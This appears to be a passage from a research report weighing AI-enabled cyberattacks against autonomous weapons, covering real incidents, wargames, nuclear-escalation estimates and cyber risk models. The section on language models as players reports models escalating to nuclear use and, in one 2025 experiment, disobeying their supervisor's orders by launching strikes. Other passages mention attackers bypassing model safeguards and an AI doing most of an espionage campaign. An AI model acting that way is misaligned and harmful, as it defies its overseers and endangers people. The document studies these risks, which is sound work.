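
Security experts found no sign of AI in the hacking of European supermarket refrigerators. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the NCSC, said "this wasn't an AI attack", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). The refrigerators were connected directly to the internet, many ran obsolete software, and some still had their default passwords. The hackers used a Chinese-made search tool to find them. They could apparently hit 700 sites in one night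 with ordinary tools, although that sounds like a scale AI would make possible.

It is less clear who was responsible. France blames Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges* reports as evidence that the hackers used computer infrastructure investigators could tie to the unit, that their methods resembled its earlier attacks, and that they left traces of Farsi. The unit has a record of such attacks, having hacked industrial controllers in several American states in 2023 and 2024. The American government advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more recent attacks by Iran-linked hackers caused disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

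Nobody has established who carried out the November attacks. Iran denies involvement. A journalist quoted in Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* says American intelligence agencies suspected Iran, but with only "low confidence". Two groups of pro-Russian hackers claimed attacks on refrigerators across Europe, although security researchers doubted their claims. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reports that Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, thinks Iranians may have done the work for another state, since the choice of targets looks more Russian to her. Language and methods can be imitated, so the link to the Iranian unit's infrastructure is probably the strongest part of the French case.

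### Ukraine: many drones, few of them autonomous

In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament, told The New York Times that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties in the war in Ukraine. Nobody can measure that share exactly, because soldiers often have wounds from several weapons and each side exaggerates the other's losses. But even half that share would mean that drones have killed or wounded far more people than all known cyberattacks.

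Most of these casualties involved FPV drones, whose pilots choose whom to hit and have targeted civilians. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. A UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on people in and around the city of Kherson, which had killed almost 150 civilians, amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

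Aguirre argues that machines would remove a human restraint on massacres. In the Kherson attacks, the pilots could see that their victims were unarmed and attacked anyway. Autonomy might remove some restraint, but human control has not been a reliable protection. But each pilot could attack only a few people at a time, which limited the death toll.

Software is taking over part of the drone pilot's work. In a common arrangement, the pilot selects a target and the software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer makes it miss. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

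drones needed per hit = 1 ÷ success rate

At a success rate of 10 to 20 percent, an army needs 5 to 10 drones for each hit. At 70 to 80 percent, it needs fewer than 2. The higher rate exceeds the 50 percent that Aguirre assumed, but it applies to drones sent at targets a person had already found, and a hit on a truck may kill nobody. Bondar's figures also rely heavily on interviews with people in Ukraine's programme, not on a controlled trial. They suggest that AI guidance can overcome jamming, but they don't show how well a swarm would find people unaided.

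Unlike drones with this kind of guidance, Russia's V2U may be an autonomous weapon. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer made for AI. Investigators can find such a computer in the wreckage and learn from its software what the drone could do, but not whether a person chose the target on its last flight.

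### Libya, Sudan, Gaza and Iran

The same uncertainty applies to the best-known candidate for the first attack by an autonomous weapon. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used drones and weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 to pursue retreating troops in 2020. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many newspapers concluded that a robot had killed someone without a human deciding that it should.

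The panel described no particular attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen a target, and it did not report that the weapon had killed anyone. The manufacturer says a human operator approves each strike. The weapon may have attacked people autonomously, but no public evidence shows that it did.

Drone strikes in Sudan have killed many more people, but there is no public evidence that the drones were autonomous. In December 2025, drones hit a kindergarten and then a hospital in the town of Kalogi, killing 114 people, including 63 children, according to the World Health Organization. The drones repeatedly struck people who had come to help, which suggests that someone was choosing the targets, although nobody outside the attacking force can be certain.

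Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to propose people to kill in Gaza, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Israel's military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said analysts check each target independently.

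Lavender may have contributed to far more deaths than any autonomous weapon has, although it is not an autonomous weapon itself. Nobody has published a count of the deaths that resulted from its recommendations, so its share of the more than 70,000 deaths reported in Gaza is unknown.

AI has played a similar part in attacks on Iran. The Associated Press reported that before Israel launched smuggled drones from inside the country in June 2025, officers had used AI to sort intelligence and help identify targets. Just Security's examples from the war that began in February 2026 also concern software that advises people or automates steps around a strike. Neither account describes a weapon that chose its own targets.

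The best-documented death from a weapon that fired without a human decision was an accident that happened much earlier, in April 2003. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how an American Patriot air-defence system mistook a U.S. Navy jet over Iraq for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A commander had ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

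| Incident | Deaths | Cost | Who or what chose the target | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | No increase found in English hospitals | About $4 billion | A program following fixed rules | Good on the culprit, rough on cost |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | About $10 billion | Russian hackers at first, then fixed rules | Good on the culprit, rough on cost |
| Ransomware in U.S. hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42 to 67 Medicare patients | No total | Criminals | A careful statistical estimate that identifies no individual victims |
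| Synnovis, 2024 | 1, with other contributing factors | About £33 million | Criminals | An investigation by the hospital |
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | None reported | Unknown | Human hackers, with AI doing 80–90% of the work | Anthropic's own records |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None reported | Unknown | AI agents | OpenAI's records and an outside review |
| French refrigerators, 2026 | None reported | Tens of millions of euros | Human hackers, with no sign of AI | France blames Iran, but U.S. agencies were less sure |
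| Patriot accident, 2003 | 1 | One fighter jet | The weapon | Well documented |
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly the weapon | Describes a capability, with no specific attack |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Tens of thousands from drones | Unknown | Mostly human pilots | Good on the scale, poor on exact numbers |
| Kalogi, Sudan, 2025 | 114 | Unknown | Probably human operators | Good on deaths, poor on how the drones worked |
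| Gaza, since 2023 | Unknown share of more than 70,000 | Unknown | Officers approving AI recommendations | Anonymous officers, whom the military disputes |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Unknown share of the war dead | Unknown | People with advice from AI | Few public details |

Drones have killed far more people than cyberattacks overall, but the toll from attacks in which a machine demonstrably chose the target is close to zero for both. Anyone who cites Ukraine's drone casualties as evidence about autonomous weapons would also have to explain why WannaCry and NotPetya, which at least spread without human direction, shouldn't count as evidence about AI cyber agents.

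### Why it is hard to prove that a machine decided

The damage from a drone attack may not show whether the drone was piloted or autonomous. To find out, investigators would need the drone's internal records, which the explosion often destroys, or the operator's radio traffic, which the army keeps secret. A News notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Manufacturers may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to sell it, while armies have a reason to say that a person was in charge.

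AI involvement in a cyberattack is at least as hard to detect from outside. The victim sees only commands arriving on its computers, which could have come from a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne told Reuters, in an interview quoted by Hindustan Times, that with an exposed control panel even "a teenager and an intelligence service would look much the same". An attack's speed and volume can suggest that it was automated, but automated attacks don't necessarily use AI.

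Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it can see what users ask its models to do. Nobody else can see those requests when attackers run a downloaded model on their own computers. The known cases therefore come mostly from companies that monitor their products, and other AI-enabled attacks may be counted as ordinary ones. Known cases of autonomous weapons are similarly biased, since most evidence comes from wreckage or from one side in a war.

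### Past harm and rare extreme events

No cyberattack or drone attack has come close to killing a million people. How much comfort that offers depends on how long the danger has existed. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same each year and the years are independent, then:

chance of no catastrophe in n years = (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

Even if the yearly chance of a disaster were 26 percent, ten years would pass without one about one time in twenty. With a yearly chance of 78 percent, two years would pass without one about as often. These figures don't show that the true chance is anywhere near that high, but capable AI cyber agents have existed for such a short time that the lack of a disaster rules out very little.

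Averages can also mislead, because a few huge events may do most of the harm. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studied wars between states from 1823 to 2003, found that the number of wars falls slowly as the death toll rises:

share of wars with more than x deaths ∝ x^(−0.53)

By this formula, wars 100 times as deadly are only about 11 times as rare, so they add about nine times as much to the average toll. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found a similar pattern in the number of personal records stolen in data breaches, with an exponent of about 0.7. An average calculated before the largest event would be far too low.

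We can't infer from this pattern how many people a cyberattack might kill, because a thief can copy a billion records almost as easily as a thousand, but killing more people requires cutting off more essential services for longer. The number of pilots is one limit on how many people drones can kill, and autonomy could remove that limit.

Some near misses also count as zero deaths in a list of casualties, the same as attacks that could never have hurt anybody. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Adevărul, they might have caused a major accident if their program had not unexpectedly shut the plant down.

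Governments also hold back their best cyber weapons. Hutchins points out that China, Russia and the United States build tools for future operations, so outsiders see only the tools these states have used. Peacetime attacks are therefore a poor test of what cyber weapons can do. The war in Ukraine is a better test, since Russia has had strong reasons to do serious damage there. In December 2023, Russian hackers cut off service to about 24 million customers of the telephone company Kyivstar, some of them for days, but the attack did not cause mass deaths. Russia has relied mainly on missiles and drones to keep Ukrainian cities without electricity.

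That choice is the strongest recorded evidence that cyberattacks are less deadly than physical weapons. But it concerns attacks planned and carried out largely by people, and the agents that solved AISI's hardest range did not exist in 2023. The evidence on drones from the war in Ukraine is also limited. Both sides have used drones on an enormous scale, but mostly against soldiers and with a pilot for each drone, and neither has released hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones over a city.

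## Escalation to a wider war: theory and wargames

Many authors expect autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks to do the most harm as risk factors, by helping to start or widen a war, because the possible death toll is so large. A nuclear war could kill a million people in several regions within hours. Maas and colleagues report that a 1962 American war plan would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied such plans for the U.S. government, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide.

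### Aguirre's estimate of expected deaths

Aguirre put numbers on this idea in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the essay that also contains his estimate of 400 dollars per death. He cites estimates that the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades is between 0.5 and 20 percent, and he expects such a war to kill 1 to 7 billion people in its first year. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise the chance of war by a tenth of itself, for example from 10 percent to 11 percent:

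extra expected deaths = chance of nuclear war × relative increase × deaths in the war

low end: 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000

high end: 0.20 × 0.1 × 7 billion = 140 million, which Aguirre gives as 150 million

He does not explain how he arrived at the figure of one tenth, and the result is proportional to it. The middle column below uses a 10 percent chance of war and 4 billion deaths, the average values a sceptic suggested in the discussion under the essay.

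| Change in the chance of nuclear war | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by a tenth | 500,000 more deaths | 40 million more | 140 million more |
| Up by a hundredth | 50,000 more | 4 million more | 14 million more |
| Up by a thousandth | 5,000 more | 400,000 more | 1.4 million more |
| Down by a hundredth | 50,000 fewer | 4 million fewer | 14 million fewer |

The last row matters because autonomous weapons could also make war less likely, and nothing in the formula rules that out.

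The sceptic also estimated that the weapons might save about 650,000 lives over three decades if automation cut deaths in wars involving states, then about 87,000 a year, by a quarter. With the middle values, a relative increase of 0.16 percent in the chance of nuclear war would cancel that saving. With Aguirre's lowest values, it would take a relative increase of 13 percent, so the weapons would still save lives overall at the 10 percent he assumed. The sceptic thought 10 percent was too pessimistic but came to agree that nuclear escalation matters much more than some of the direct effects.

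The number of deaths is uncertain too. Aguirre's lower figure of 1 billion is well above the 600 million that Ellsberg recalled. Estimates in the billions depend largely on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests. Maas and colleagues cite predictions that even a limited exchange could put 2 billion people at risk of starvation, but note that some scientists dispute the models.

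Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, studied how new technologies affect deterrence. They found that a single technology is typically "an enabler, not a prime cause" of deterrence failure, and that small improvements in capability are rarely decisive. They saw the greatest risk where several technologies worsen an existing source of conflict. This is a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons alone would raise the chance of nuclear war by a tenth. But with the middle values, even an increase of a thousandth would mean 400,000 expected deaths, so the risk is not negligible.

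Aguirre's formula can't show which threat is worse, because assuming that AI-enabled cyberattacks also raise the chance of nuclear war by a tenth would give the same number of deaths. The sceptic argued that campaigners should compare the case against autonomous weapons with the case against other new military technology, including AI-enabled cyberweapons.

In the same discussion, Aguirre shared his intuition that autonomous weapons would pose a global catastrophic risk mainly through escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term and unless they could replicate themselves, and he asked whether anyone knew of other scenarios. Although he argued that swarms could be weapons of mass destruction, he did not expect them to cause a global catastrophe mainly by killing people directly. His exception for weapons that replicate would cover the self-copying cyber agents that worry Dubber and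 Lazar, but not drones that need a factory.

### Why autonomous weapons might make wars start or spread

Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Aguirre thinks leaders would attack more readily if they risked no soldiers, and he adds that they may be able to hide their role in an attack. Autonomous weapons could also upset the balance of power, since a country can improve software much faster than it can build ships and aircraft.

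Aguirre worries most about fights between autonomous weapons. A commander wants to know how a weapon will behave, but an enemy who can also predict this can trap or evade the weapon. Each side therefore has a reason to make its weapons less predictable, and also to make them react faster than the other side's. Aguirre expects this competition to produce clashes that nobody can foresee and that move too quickly for people to stop. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the same worry about "flash wars". It adds that planners might rely on AI recommendations whose reasoning they can't check.

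The sceptic replied that making conflict easier to start doesn't necessarily make severe conflict more likely. If the first clash destroys machines and kills nobody, the victim has less reason to retaliate. He also asked how weapons could seem safe to the people using them and still create a risk of dangerous escalation. The most likely answer is that leaders misjudge the risk. A strike by machines spares the attacker's soldiers, but it may kill people on the other side, whose government can respond however it likes. Aguirre cited American drone strikes as evidence that low risk makes violence more frequent, though he conceded that they had not led to war so far.

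Similar reasoning applies to cyberattacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI improves attacks more than defences, cyber conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect, which would raise the risk of retaliation against the wrong country.

### Six routes from military AI to nuclear use

Maas and colleagues set out six ways military AI could lead to nuclear war. Most involve nuclear command, meaning the sensors, communication links, weapons and people a state needs to order a nuclear strike and to prevent an unauthorised one.

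| Route | How it could lead to nuclear use | Does it involve cyber intrusion? | Does it involve autonomous weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes launch decisions | A system authorises a launch or picks targets without human supervision | No | Yes, if the system can launch by itself |
| Leaders decide under pressure | Faster forces, or the fear of them, leave less time to check a warning | No | Possibly, if they set the pace |
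| AI in supporting systems | A failure in a power grid or intelligence network disrupts nuclear command | Possibly, if an intruder causes the failure | Not necessarily |
| Distorted information | False reports mislead leaders about an attack | Possibly, if an intruder plants them | No |
| AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command | Hackers disrupt warning or launch systems | Yes | No |
| Changes in the nuclear balance | Drones track submarines, so a country fears losing its ability to retaliate | No | Possibly, though unarmed drones could do it |

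Maas and colleagues presented these routes as hypothetical and did not estimate how likely each is, so the number of rows for each threat does not show which threat is greater.

Cyber intrusion is dangerous even when the hackers have no interest in nuclear weapons. Some countries use the same bases and communication links for conventional and nuclear forces. If hackers break into such a link to delay conventional missiles, the victim may mistake the intrusion for preparation for a nuclear first strike. Maas and colleagues give China as an example of a country with weapons that can serve both purposes, whereas Britain's nuclear command supports no conventional operations. Even without nuclear weapons of its own, a third country or a criminal group could also provoke a war between two nuclear powers by breaking into the systems of one of them. Maas and colleagues call this catalytic escalation.

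An autonomous drone could cause a similar misunderstanding. If a country's underwater drones follow a rival's nuclear-armed submarines, the rival can't easily tell whether the drones are watching or preparing to attack, and it may decide to use its missiles before it loses them. Because the drones can remain in place much longer than a crewed vessel, the rival has more time to become afraid.

Handing the launch decision to a machine seems the least likely of the six for now. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This makes any intrusion into that system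 especially dangerous, though the law doesn't state that a computer would give the order.

Partial automation has a precedent in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the late Cold War. Maas and colleagues describe it as able to launch the country's missiles semi-automatically during a crisis if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained part of the system.

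### The automated border

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a war that could kill almost everyone, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In their scenario, robots make each country more self-sufficient, so governments trade less and have less to lose from conflict. Armies replace soldiers with drones, controlled first by human operators and later by AI, until fleets of tens of millions of drones guard hostile borders.

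In one scenario, governments write their "red lines" into their drones' software, and leaders who want to look tough during negotiations tighten the rules. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack at once. That attack crosses another line and sets off a larger response. Leaders find it hard to undo the rules, partly because doing so looks weak to voters. The fighting spreads across the world and continues even as people die out.

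The story's early steps are plausible. Governments already threaten automatic responses to make their threats more believable, and a rule that nobody can quickly cancel could turn a border incident into a battle. The last steps are much harder to accept, because drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and the war could continue without people only if machines also ran the mines and factories. Critch and Tsimerman assume that automation has gone a long way towards this. They wrote the story to show how AI could kill everyone, and they do not estimate how likely that is.

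Cyberattacks play a smaller part in their taxonomy. In another scenario, a robotics company secretly attacks its government's computers to distract it. The government identifies the company and responds with force, and the conflict spreads to other companies and countries. The deaths come later, when one of the companies releases a biological weapon.

### Games with human players

Researchers can test some of these ideas with wargames. Players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis, and the researchers record what they do.

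*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports a wargame in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve, much as leaders tighten the drones' rules in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

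This is direct evidence that inadvertent escalation can happen in a game, but RAND called the work exploratory. A single game can't show whether the same players would have escalated anyway with crewed ships and aircraft. Another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), did compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, but it examined how they would perform in small battles between American and Russian troops, not whether a war would spread.

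In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave groups of military professionals similar crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that lost a drone responded less forcefully. The groups were also more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions, so drones could make small incidents more common but less likely to escalate.

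A real case fits this result. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The players reasoned the same way, though one case can't prove that the result holds generally.

Lin-Greenberg's results partly support the sceptic's reply to Aguirre. His wargames tested what happens when a country loses a drone flown by a human pilot. They did not cover an autonomous weapon killing another country's soldiers by mistake, which would give that country a much stronger reason to retaliate.

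Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the U.S. Naval War College, reviewed six of the college's wargames from 2011 to 2016 in *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017). Players usually waited until conventional fighting had begun before launching cyberattacks, and they rarely answered a cyberattack with military force. Sarah Kreps and Schneider surveyed the American public for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Respondents were also less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that did the same damage.

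The most relevant experiment on nuclear command is *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. In it, 580 players in just over 100 teams acted as national leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command, some learned that their own was vulnerable, some learned both, and some learned neither.

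Teams that could hack the enemy became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not make vulnerable teams rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them, but some of these teams wanted to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch if the leaders lost contact. A cyber threat could therefore push a country towards the kind of automated launch system in Maas and colleagues' first route. It would then make little sense to count the resulting risk under only one of the two threats.

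Judging by the wargames, a cyberattack on ordinary targets seems unlikely to start a war by itself, but the ability to disable an enemy's nuclear command looks dangerous. Losing autonomous weapons seems to calm a crisis, while autonomous weapons that react too fast may make it worse. The finding about nuclear command is better supported than the one about machine speed, because it comes from a comparison among many teams instead of a single exploratory game.

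### Language models as players

Since 2024 researchers have also had AI models play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models from 2023 each run eight invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, all five escalated, even when the game began without a conflict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common and extreme violence was rare. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

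Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

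At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When a model used or threatened nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

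Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Payne's program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the affected player. GPT-5.2 had chosen extreme actions short of all-out war, and the program replaced them with all-out war. The same could happen if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned during a crisis and the other side thought the attack was deliberate. But Payne set the frequency of accidents, so the games can't show how often they would happen in reality.

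Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation. They asked eight models what a country should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. The models gave about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, then:

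chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.98³¹ = 47 percent

That is still only half of Payne's 95 percent. Payne's models also faced an opponent who kept escalating, remembered earlier betrayals and played to win, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. For 24 percent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

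People sometimes use such experiments as evidence about autonomous weapons. In its discussion of these weapons, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that military AI systems consistently recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists, including nuclear escalation. The experiments above don't support such a broad claim. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but their game had no nuclear options. Rivera's and Payne's games included nuclear options but had no human players to compare the models with.

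These experiments also test a different use of AI from autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. An AI system can recognise tanks for a drone or carry out a cyberattack without advising a president or deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The results matter most for governments that ask language models for advice in a crisis. They would bear on autonomous weapons or cyberattacks only if a similar model decided when to use them.

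### What games can show about real leaders

Wargame players know that nobody will die. They may take risks to see what happens, or use a new weapon because they can tell the researchers are interested in it. Real leaders have more time than players in some crises and less in others, and they have to live with the result. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites John Emery's suggestion that abstract, computer-assisted games are more likely to end in nuclear use because they hide the moral consequences. If he is right, text games between language models may exaggerate the danger of escalation most, since they are the most abstract.

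Wargames could also understate the danger. Players have not gone days without sleep or lost relatives in the first attack, as leaders in a real war might have. A game's designer may also leave out the malfunction that would start a real war.

Detecting Aguirre's one-tenth increase would require far more teams than anyone has assembled. If 20 percent of teams used nuclear weapons when both sides had only crewed forces, and 22 percent did when both had autonomous weapons, researchers would need about 6,500 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had about a hundred teams in total. Language models could play 13,000 games, but the results would describe the models' behavior rather than people's. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers first work out where models reason like people and where they don't.

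In wargames, comparisons between groups are more informative than totals. If teams that can hack an enemy's nuclear command plan bolder attacks than teams that can't, the difference probably comes from the hacking ability, because both kinds of team know they are playing a game. Real leaders might be more cautious overall but still become overconfident if they had the same ability. Games can also reveal dangers that planners missed, such as a government automating its missiles because it fears hackers will cut it off from them.

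## Probability estimates from risk models, surveys and forecasts

Aguirre guessed that autonomous weapons would raise the chance of nuclear war by a tenth, and researchers could not check that guess with any wargame so far. A risk model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones, some of which researchers can compare with data. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published nine such models for AI-enabled cyberattacks in December 2025. No well-known public models of this kind exist for autonomous weapons, so most comparisons of the two threats rely on people's overall judgement.

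### Nine models of familiar attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from each kind of attack by multiplying four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

They start with a world in which AI doesn't help hackers, then estimate how each number changes when hackers have a model of a given ability. They assume the hackers can use all of that ability, having either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or altered a downloaded model.

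The nine models cover invoice fraud by email, data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of logins, attacks that flood websites with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large electricity companies, and espionage against an arms manufacturer. The attackers range from an amateur with $1,000 to the best hacking unit of a leading state.

The model of an attack on a large electricity company comes closest to a catastrophe. In it, state hackers open the circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off roughly a million customers. They want to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. Even if each customer is a household of several people, a blackout of that size couldn't plausibly kill a million people.

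Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had often happened before and left out those they considered unrealistic. This suits a company deciding which defences to buy, but it excludes the self-copying agent that worries Dubber and Lazar. They also measured all harm in dollars, although they note that attacks on infrastructure may kill people. The nine models therefore wouldn't give the probability of a global catastrophe even if every number in them were right.

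### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. In this model, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data and lock their files.

To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 groups and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40 percent of the gangs went after companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both stole and locked data, and that 29 percent of those got in through a flaw in a public web application. That leaves about 10 gangs. They estimated how many attacks a gang attempts each year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure.

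An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every step, so the chances multiply. The steps include getting in, running malicious code, gaining an administrator's rights and spreading to other machines, and together they give a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, because roughly 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000. With the total damage rounded to $0.8 million:

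10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues then brought in AI, using two sets of tests: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws. They described a particular task to experts and asked what a criminal gang could do with an AI that could complete that task and every easier one. They chose this method because an expert would find it hard to say what a score of 55 percent means for a gang.

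They therefore had to convert each score into a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench puzzles, so they treated it as able to solve roughly the 20 easiest. Among those 20, the hardest task they had selected took the fastest human team 43 minutes. On BountyBench, an OpenAI model had found the flaws ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added the ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws. They call the procedure imperfect, and it isn't clear why adding ranks should measure ability.

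Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, then estimated each number at five levels of difficulty, discussed their answers and estimated again. Because this took a lot of the experts' time, Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts for all nine models. The simulated experts were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist. A computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them to produce a range for the total loss.

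| | Without useful AI | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
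| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Yearly loss, most likely value | $102 million, by simple multiplication | $103 million | $196 million |
| Yearly loss, 5th to 95th percentile | – | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The AI figures in this table come from the simulated experts. The yearly losses of $102 million without AI and $103 million with the AI of late 2025 aren't comparable, because the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a very lopsided range. Multiplying the best guesses for the AI of late 2025 in the same way gives a loss of about $260 million, and doing so for AI that masters both benchmarks gives about $590 million. This shortcut ignores the uncertainty, but it suggests that AI multiplied the loss by two and a half and could multiply it by nearly six.

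The width of the range matters more than either total. For the AI of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, even though the crime is common and has years of records. Human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups differed by only 6 percent on average on the chance of completing each step, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70 percent lower for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the costs.

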